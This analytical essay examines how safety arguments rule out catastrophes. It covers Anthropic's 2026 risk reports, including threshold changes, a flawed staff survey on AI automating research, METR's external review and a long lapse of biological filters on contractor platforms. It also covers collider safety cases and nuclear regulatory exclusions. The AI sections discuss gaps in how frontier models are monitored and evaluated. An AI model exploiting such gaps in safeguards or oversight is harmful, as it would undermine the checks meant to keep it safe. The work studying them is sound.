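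Anthropic changed the threshold on 26 May 2026. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The new wording, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes to do the whole job, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

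The new wording is a better claim because it specifies the actor, the outcome and a baseline, which is a world with only the best AI of 2023. The old phrase "significantly help" is vague, and might cover a good search engine. Anthropic wrote that it changed the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". This is plausible, but a single line in a list of changes is too little for readers to judge whether the old threshold focused on the wrong threat.

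The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August the company said its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. The timing of the new wording matters because, under the old wording, "might" would have left open whether the models met the threshold, much as it was left open for Opus 4 in 2025.

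Two verdicts of "threshold not met" don't show that a danger has stayed the same if the threshold changed between them. The danger may have grown but stayed below a higher threshold. A developer can avoid this confusion by judging its models against both the old and new wordings for a while. Anthropic partly did this when it admitted that its models might give significant uplift.

Anthropic's August report also included rough probabilities. According to Zvi, the company estimated a 1–10% chance that a given group would attempt such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or not. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With about ten such groups, the total would match the range Zvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

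Zvi thinks the figures are too low. Anthropic had cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, which makes its 1–10% estimate for the chance of an attempt look odd. Dangerous microbes have also escaped from laboratories before. Better AI would raise the chance of success. The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a government that expects to succeed has more reason to try. Even on Anthropic's numbers, the chance of something worse than COVID-19 is 1 in 50 per decade, which is much too high to dismiss.

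Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, and again concluded that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it was thin. It consisted mostly of specialists' opinions, and only three specialists gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The computing budget may also have been too small, and the model might have scored higher with a larger one. In one automated test, human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Those tokens cost about $50 at list prices, whereas the same hours of a specialist's time would have cost several hundred dollars. Anthropic gave outside groups an early version of the model to study other risks, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical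 and biological risks.

### A survey of sixteen employees

AI that could carry out research by itself might speed up the development of AI and weapons faster than anyone could respond. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently, and that doing so took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most of one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, when a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that the model was equal to an entry-level researcher.

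Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether, within three months and with better tools and scaffolding, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. According to the February report, none of them believed that it met the threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not replace junior AI researchers could not automate AI research. It also reasoned that AI research would probably be the first field to be automated, so the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low.

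METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found weaknesses throughout this argument. The most serious was that the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at one in a thousand would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Even if every employee had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the chance was low, let alone very low.

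Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 answers were below 50%, some after a follow-up conversation, and one was missing.

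METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the worrying answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. If several of the five respondents Anthropic followed up with had misunderstood the question, some of the eleven it did not follow up with may have too.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the top that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the danger in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people could answer well even with neutral wording, because its own trials with software developers had given it reason to question how accurately people judge AI's effect on their work.

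METR's other main objection would hold even if the survey were perfect. AI progress could become dangerously fast without full automation, for example if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction of research. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry covered "dramatic" acceleration, and the company tracked the pace of progress, which it thought had been fairly steady. But it had low confidence in that estimate, and its case rested on the absence of full automation. METR also wanted an argument, preferably with evidence, for the assumption that AI research would be automated before weapons research.

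Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

METR's outside evidence is good. A company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, but many thousands of people were using the model, and some of them would surely have boasted. However, this evidence came from months of public use, which nobody had when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic turned out to be right, but its argument was weak, and anyone relying on the same argument won't notice when the conclusion stops being true for a later model.

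METR recommended adding an answer option such as "less than 1%", surveying more people, using neutral wording and tracking other signs of acceleration, including research spending. Zvi describes a harder test that Anthropic had by August. It measures how many real problems from the company's past work a model can correctly diagnose. The reported score was 62.8%, and Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Anthropic now called the risk "low", with less confidence than before.

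The threshold for automated research has moved too. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that even if AI was greatly speeding up research, it would not count the threshold as crossed if other factors slowed progress by as much. It argued that the overall trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. This time it gave its reasoning in full, so readers can challenge it, for example by objecting that the other factors could disappear suddenly.

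### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's case on known weapons depended on its filters, but in August 2026 it disclosed that they had not been running everywhere. According to The Next Web, the biological filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations.

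Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a novice attacker. Anthropic admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety tests, and 62 came from neither. Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 of the safety tests, and found a handful of conversations with possible dual use but no clear misuse. This is fairly reassuring, though it depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would have missed. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

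The gap weakened the February argument more. Anthropic's February report had listed eight ways an attacker might get help from its models, one of them redacted. It had also described regular tests that sent identical prompts through Anthropic's own platform and those of Amazon and Google to check that the filters worked on each. These tests did not reveal the gap, and Anthropic later wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

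Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. Zvi considered this the right lesson, and was struck by how long such mistakes go unnoticed. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained access to the powerful Mythos Preview model and could use it without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

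### Who should check, and what they need to see

METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on weapons, and reading them would probably not have revealed the missing filters. A reviewer can spot a bad argument by reading a document, but has to examine the system to discover that a filter is off. The records would not have helped much either, because the setting that disabled the filters had also disabled the records. To find the problem, someone would have had to send a forbidden question through a contractor's account and see whether the model answered.

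For its review of the section on research, METR received the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. This access clearly improved the review, since an outsider with only the public report could not have known that the lowest survey answer was "less than 50%" or that one answer was missing. For an earlier review, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

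METR was less independent than it would have liked. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it made no redactions. Because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, outsiders would probably have noticed if it never appeared. Still, reviewers may soften their work if they know the company can block it. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

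The review was also slow. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May, months after the model went on sale. By then Anthropic had the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos 5, had the widest access of any reviewer but was the least independent. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented anything. After 24 minutes, Claude called the section it had reviewed largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. They are useful, but a company's own model can't replace an outside reviewer, especially when part of the question is whether that model can be trusted.

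An outside reviewer would ideally have the same access as Claude, plus the raw survey answers, permission to test the model with and without its safeguards, and enough time before release to change the decision. No single reviewer needs to cover everything. METR said it lacked the expertise to judge weapons and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's policy lets the company give different sections to different specialists.

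For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies withheld no information important to its conclusions from the published version. A common assessment makes developers easier to compare than four separate sets of tests would.

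Anthropic's current policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It promises reviewers a nearly unredacted report and lets them publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic must arrange such a review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that it judges to have crossed the threshold for automated research. If it wrongly concludes that a model falls below the threshold, it does not have to arrange a review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand a review whether or not these conditions are met. As of August, it had not done so, according to The Next Web.

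## Allowing for a flaw in the argument itself

Outside reviewers make a bad argument less likely to be accepted, but they make mistakes too. Anyone who relies on a rule-out therefore has to allow for some chance that it is wrong. When the claimed risk is very small, this chance can matter more than the claimed risk.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways, and their probabilities add up:

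P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things both happening is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". A report that puts a risk at one in a billion supplies only P(X|A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose the report looks very solid, so a reader sees only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Even if there is a flaw, the reader thinks that the catastrophe is unlikely and gives it another one in 1,000. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

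Almost all of this risk comes from the case in which the report is wrong. The reader's total would barely change if the report's authors had instead calculated one in a trillion, or even shown the catastrophe to be impossible, because a proof of impossibility sets only the first term to zero. With the fear of igniting the atmosphere, for example, only the second term remained.

A flaw can also mean that a danger is smaller than estimated. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises it. For larger risks the correction is trivial, and might turn 10% into 10.001%.

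Ord and colleagues used journal retractions to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. In a large biomedical database, about 6 in 100,000 papers had been retracted. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. But a report on whether a machine will destroy the world gets more hostile readers than most biomedical papers, so it may be less likely to contain an undetected error.

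### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is the general science, such as the law of gravity. The model applies it to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when working out an asteroid's path. If T, M and C mean that the theory and model are adequate and the calculations correct, then

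P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The theory and model only have to be accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's physics is strictly false but perfectly adequate for most asteroids.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the rate at which heat flows through it, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He could not allow for the heat that radioactivity produces inside the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, whereas a physicist who left it out today would be making a modelling error.

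The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers expected, because their model was wrong. Ord and colleagues write that the designers understood the relevant theory but had left out the large contribution of one ingredient. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Anthropic's first Risk Report similarly omitted the contractors' platforms from its list of ways to get help from a model.

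NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Calculation mistakes like this are common even when lives are at stake. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the times they give a drug. Ord and colleagues think risk assessors are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

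Each kind of error needs its own check. Repeating Kelvin's calculation would have given the same wrong answer, and so would repeating the Castle Bravo calculation with the same list of reactions.

### The cosmic-ray argument

The fullest public argument of this kind has been about particle colliders. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it would make a black hole. Others feared vacuum decay, in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. The most discussed danger was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the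 Earth.

The standard reply is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already produced on Earth the equivalent of about 100,000 complete experimental programmes of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at the CERN laboratory near Geneva.

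In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) set out to close a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris keeps moving very fast, and a strangelet in it would probably break up in its next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive. The Moon's survival therefore might not be evidence that RHIC is safe.

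Dar and colleagues looked instead at cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. They estimated how often this happens and reasoned that any slow strangelets would drift with the surrounding gas until it formed new stars. A strangelet would then convert its star into strange matter, causing an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy every 1,000 years and would have noticed many extra ones. This put the chance of making a dangerous strangelet below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year, so by this estimate the yearly risk was below 2 in a billion.

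Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that their risk bound of 2 in a billion per year, multiplied by 500 million years, is 1, so the bound is consistent with near-certain destruction at some point in that time. He also multiplied the bound for RHIC's planned ten years by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He added that the figure was only an upper limit, and that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct.

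According to Kent, an early draft of Brookhaven's own safety review said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed the claim after he complained, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to have the experiment reauthorised based on the revised text.

Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound of 2 in a billion. A mistake in the argument would not itself cause a disaster, so the 0.3% must be multiplied by P(X|not A), the chance of disaster given a mistake. The product will still exceed the original bound unless P(X|not A) is below about one in 1.5 million.

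Some of the steps were also less secure than they looked. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and listed assumptions that might fail. For example, strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They could then destroy the Earth if a collider made them, but those made in space would decay before they reached a star. Kent did not think this likely, but he argued that nobody can claim a bound of one in a billion without being about equally sure of every assumption behind it.

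### Evidence from survivors

Suppose a researcher asks a thousand living skydivers whether both of their parachutes have ever failed on the same jump. Almost all will say no, however often this happens, because those who would say yes are dead. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found the same flaw in the argument that the Earth must be safe because it has lasted so long. Even if a typical region of space were destroyed every 10,000 years, anyone alive to make that argument would be living in a region that had escaped.

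The researcher could avoid the problem by examining other people's parachutes. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly looked at objects whose destruction we would have survived and could have observed. The other planets in the solar system have not collapsed into black holes or strange matter, and the sky contains many stars more than 10 billion years old.

This doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe a place it had already destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If destruction were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier, before their region of space was hit. That the Earth formed so late suggests that such events happen less than about once per billion years in any one place. Brookhaven's reviewers had suggested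 that natural collisions would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

Brookhaven's reviewers bounded the probability of vacuum decay by dividing the number of collisions planned for RHIC by the number of comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us. They got 2 in 10³⁶ over the machine's lifetime. The corrected bound is one in 10¹¹ over ten years. The original bound was too low by a factor of more than 10²⁴, even though the calculation contained no arithmetic mistakes.

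Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the repair contains a "fundamental error". A black hole or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, so we can't infer from its formation date how often such things happen. This is correct, but it matters less for vacuum decay, the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument, because vacuum decay would also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. Kent's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that on cautious assumptions Brookhaven's analysis supported a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000, which would weaken the bound to one in 10 billion per year.

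RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published. Ord and colleagues treat the flaw they identified as a demonstrated failure of an important safety report. That is fair for vacuum decay, but the supernova argument was unaffected because it relied on distant stars.

The same bias can distort any safety record when a disaster would have left nobody to record it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that it erases or skews the evidence of natural catastrophes in the Earth's past. The bias is much weaker for disasters with many survivors. For example, we would know if terrorists had killed a million people with a virus in 1990.

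### Three arguments about black holes

Physicists changed their case that colliders would not create dangerous black holes several times. Johnson (2017) recounts in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that in 1999 they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts black holes emit as they lose energy. In 2004 a respected specialist questioned that theory, and nobody had observed the radiation.

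So CERN commissioned a new study. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments, each of which assumes that the one before it has failed:

1. The black holes would evaporate. Several derivations lead to Hawking radiation, and quantum theory also implies that a heavy object will decay unless some conservation law forbids it. No known law would protect these black holes.
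2. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped them. Both are still here. The LHC could be dangerous only if its black holes lost their charge without evaporating, and physicists know of no consistent theory in which that happens.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or they would already have destroyed dense stars.

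The third argument takes up most of the paper. How fast a black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to grow than the solar system has left. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, the dense remains of dead stars, long before they reached their observed ages. The two ranges cover every possible distance and overlap between 1.5 and 20 nanometres. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a further check.

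White dwarfs are also far enough away that astronomers would have survived to notice them missing, so survivorship bias does not spoil this evidence.

### When arguments only look independent

If three arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and they fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. Now suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a shared flaw that would defeat all of them. With c for the chance of the shared flaw and q for the chance that each argument fails by itself,

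P(all three fail) = c + (1 − c) × q³

The total is now about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times as high as before. Adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

The first two black-hole arguments share some physics, because black holes are thought to lose their charge through a quantum process much like the one that makes them evaporate. This partly helps the case for safety. If the physics of evaporation is wrong, the black holes may well keep their charge and stop harmlessly in the Earth or Sun. But if physicists misunderstand black holes, we cannot be very sure how they lose charge. Giddings and Mangano describe how one process could occur without the other, since one takes place outside the black hole's edge and the other across it. The white dwarf argument is more independent because it relies mainly on how matter behaves at a distance from a black hole,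 where physicists have tested their theories well.

Some physicists suggested that theory and cosmic-ray evidence together were reassuring about strangelets, even if neither was enough alone. Kent warned that the two are not independent, because the cosmic-ray bounds also use theoretical assumptions. If the theory of strangelets is wrong, the bounds may be wrong for the same reason.

Reviewers can also share a weakness. In 2007 a magnet unit at the LHC burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said that four engineering reviews had missed the same mistake. Johnson notes that most of the experts able to judge the collider's safety had some connection with CERN. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review worked there, including Mangano, whose paper supplied the review's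 main argument on black holes. Another of the five, John Ellis, later called the outcome of such reviews a "foregone conclusion", though he added that the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate its safety arguments. These connections don't show that the reviewers made a mistake, but they make agreement among them weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts.

Ord and colleagues recommend having separate people repeat the calculations, and looking for different theories and models that lead to the same answer. They also suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that it is real, then letting each criticise the other over several rounds.

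### Pencils, dragons and guesswork

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula gives no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though no one can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Nobody has suggested a way for a falling pencil to do this, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, so the two imaginary risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists had described specific mechanisms by which it might cause harm, and switching it off would avoid them.

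The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed made a similar joke when he told the *New York Times* that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up". He meant that quantum mechanics gives almost anything a tiny probability. Johnson rightly calls this a straw man, since the critics were worried about black holes that the machine might produce according to published theories. Still, the reply about pencils leaves open the hard question of how plausible a mechanism has to be before it deserves a study.

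The formula also applies to the paper that introduced it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value. The 10% chance that they are right, which would make the risk one in a million, still contributes one in 10 million. The overall estimate is therefore about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure and only ten times lower than if their method were certain to be right.

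The most damaging objection is that P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is guesswork. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" of its value for the LHC, so they work backwards. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flawed safety argument is one in 10,000, then P(X|not A) has to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without an argument for it.

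This is a useful way to find out what a safety case requires, but the scepticism about the 0.15% goes too far. When an argument fails, a reader falls back on what they would have believed without it. For the LHC, that still includes the record of cosmic rays and the other layers of the argument. A mistake in the calculations on white dwarfs would not affect whether black holes evaporate. The more layers a case has, the less likely any one flaw is to lead to disaster, so P(X|not A) should be much lower for the LHC than for a case that depends on a single chain of 30 steps. For something like a new biological weapon, where people have caused similar harm before, a reader would fall back on a much higher probability of disaster.

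### The physicists' case

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk for Brookhaven, thought the search for worst cases had lost touch with physics. They wrote in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that no limit on the risk is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable in large lumps, last long enough in small ones, carry a negative charge and form in a collision far too hot for it. Each requirement contradicts what theorists expect, for partly separate reasons. Ellis and colleagues compared forming a strangelet in such heat to making an ice cube in a furnace. The Brookhaven reviewers added that assumptions which defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make strangelets more likely.

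This is a good reply to anyone who reads the bounds as estimates. A loophole in the supernova argument raises the upper bound on the risk, but the physicists never thought the real risk was near it. They were very probably right about the danger, but less convincing about how sure anyone could be. Johnson reports that CERN's chief scientist described staff as having instructions to call the probability zero instead of very small. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for the chance that a certain white dwarf would have survived by luck if dangerous black holes were possible. That figure assumed that the model of white dwarfs was right, and no human argument has so small a chance of being wrong.

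### What the running colliders have added

The Earth's survival through many years of RHIC and LHC operation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a collider had destroyed the planet quickly, nobody would be left to observe it, so the skydivers' problem applies again. A slow disaster might not be noticeable yet. In one scenario Giddings and Mangano examined, with six dimensions of space and time, a black hole would take tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth even on the most pessimistic assumptions. A couple of decades without incident at CERN could not rule out that scenario, which they excluded using white dwarfs.

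The colliders' measurements are more useful, because they test the premises of the safety arguments. Brookhaven's reviewers had to assume that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common on the Moon, resemble those between gold nuclei. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. Ellis and colleagues report that the same model, which treats the collision as a hot furnace, described the particles from both copper and gold collisions. They also found that the particles emerged with a spread of speeds at least as broad as the reviewers had assumed, which strengthened the argument from the Moon. They expected the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions to provide an initial test of the model there.

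A safe record at one energy does not automatically extend to a higher one. When Dar and colleagues applied their supernova argument to the LHC, the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000, because cosmic rays with enough energy are much rarer. That would leave a bound of only about one in 10,000 per year, and they recommended finding better arguments before the LHC began its heavy-ion experiments. Physicists have since proposed a collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. For that collider, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, recalculated how many black holes it might make and how many the Earth would trap, and considered several natural sources of black holes that earlier studies had left out.

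## How other fields drop a hazard and take it up again

No regulator told the collider physicists how small a risk had to be before they could dismiss it, or when to recheck their argument. Reactor and aircraft designers do have rules about which accidents they may set aside, and astronomers and nuclear inspectors routinely revise their conclusions as new evidence arrives. The amount of evidence required varies widely across these fields. In the United States, one exclusion shaped reactor licensing for more than eight years although nobody had published an analysis to support it.

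### Practical elimination

If a reactor's cooling fails, several more layers of protection should keep the radioactive material inside, and if those fail too, the authorities can still tell people to shelter or leave. A few kinds of accident would defeat all of these protections, such as an explosion that broke open the containment building soon after the fuel melted. The standard for such accidents is practical elimination, a term that dates from the early 1990s. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) gives guidance on applying it to new plants.

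The standard requires the designer to show that every sequence of events that could lead to an "early release" or a "large release" is either physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely. In an early release, people nearby would need protection but the authorities probably could not act in time. In a large release, protective measures limited in area and duration would not be enough.

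The IAEA prefers to rule out an accident by showing that it is physically impossible, but accepts that this applies only in very specific cases. The proof has to rest on the laws of nature and the reactor's inherent characteristics, not on a pump starting or an operator opening a valve. Similarly, an automatic shut-off valve doesn't make a gas explosion in a house impossible, because the valve can stick, but having no gas in the house does.

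Most cases therefore rest on the second ground. The designer has to show that the plant has enough protective equipment and procedures, that they have capacity to spare, and that a single cause would not disable several of them. Engineers start by listing dangerous sequences, reasoning backwards from the ways the containment could fail and forwards from individual faults. The list has to cover accidents while the reactor is shut down with its containment open, as well as accidents in the pools that hold used fuel. Working in both directions makes it less likely that the list misses a route, but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

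Under the guide, meeting a numerical probability target does not excuse the designer from further engineering analysis or from adding reasonable protection. Where a target exists, the combined probability of all the sequences has to meet it.

Experiments on reactor meltdowns are scarce, so designers often cannot quantify their uncertainty. The IAEA asks them to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. They also have to leave enough margin to avoid "cliff edges", where slightly worse conditions cause much greater harm. A sea wall, for example, may keep a town dry until the water is one centimetre higher than the wall.

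The standard is demanding, but the guide does not define "extremely unlikely" or "high level of confidence" numerically, and countries define a large release differently. Two competent regulators could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether it meets the standard.

Work on a sequence also continues after it has been eliminated in this sense. The plant still needs emergency plans, and its operator has to keep testing the equipment that the argument for elimination relies on. For instance, if the sudden failure of one large pressure vessel could wreck the reactor, the argument depends on good manufacturing and on inspections throughout the vessel's life. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA required new designs to allow for mobile power and cooling equipment, because a natural disaster can be worse than the designers assumed.

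### The accidents in Class 9

American regulators once set aside the worst reactor accidents on much weaker grounds. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of major projects they approve, including nuclear plants. On 1 December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, proposed standard assumptions for these assessments and sorted accidents into nine classes, from trivial to very serious. Class 9 covered chains of failures more severe than a plant's safety systems had to withstand. The commission accepted that the consequences could be severe but called the probability "so small that their environmental risk is extremely low". Applicants therefore did not have to discuss these accidents.

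The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over licensing, summarised the objections in a 1980 policy statement, which its secretary circulated in *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1980). Commenters had complained that the proposal included no analysis showing that Class 9 accidents were improbable enough to ignore, and that it discussed probabilities only in the most general way. Harold Denton admitted in *Accident Considerations Under NEPA*, a draft paper from the NRC's reactor office, that the commission had still not responded to these comments, made in 1971 and 1972.

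The proposal never became a final rule, but the staff followed it with few exceptions. Doing so was convenient because, according to Denton, the accident section of each environmental statement took about one person-day to prepare.

In 1975 the NRC published the final version of the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed study of the risks from nuclear plant accidents. It found that the kinds of accident in Class 9 dominated the risk. A small probability does not make a risk small unless the consequences are limited too. Suppose a plant has a minor accident once in 100 years that does $1 million of damage, and a meltdown once in 20,000 years that does $10 billion. The minor accidents would cost $10,000 a year on average, and the meltdowns $500,000.

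A review group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". The NRC therefore had neither an analysis to support the exclusion nor reliable figures to replace it.

The staff had also made an exception to the rule when a company applied to build floating nuclear plants. They examined some Class 9 accidents because a molten core could fall into the water and spread contamination. They did not find that a meltdown was more likely at sea than on land, so if low probability justified ignoring meltdowns on land, it should have justified ignoring them at sea too.

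The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 made the policy very hard to defend. Denton's staff considered moving accidents of that type into Class 8 and continuing to exclude a smaller Class 9, but rejected this option because nobody could yet say precisely where the new boundary should lie. In May 1980 the commission withdrew the proposal and abandoned the nine classes. New environmental statements would have to cover meltdowns and give about equal attention to the probability of a release and its consequences.

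Two of the five commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected to part of the new statement. The majority expected the new reviews to reach conclusions similar to the old ones, and said the change was not in itself a reason to reopen earlier cases. Gilinsky and Bradford called this "absolutely inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal". That August, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality agreed with them. It also wanted early reviews of reactors that had only just begun construction, while changes to the design or site were still practical. Of the 95 reactors with at least limited permission to build, about 19 were less than 20% complete.

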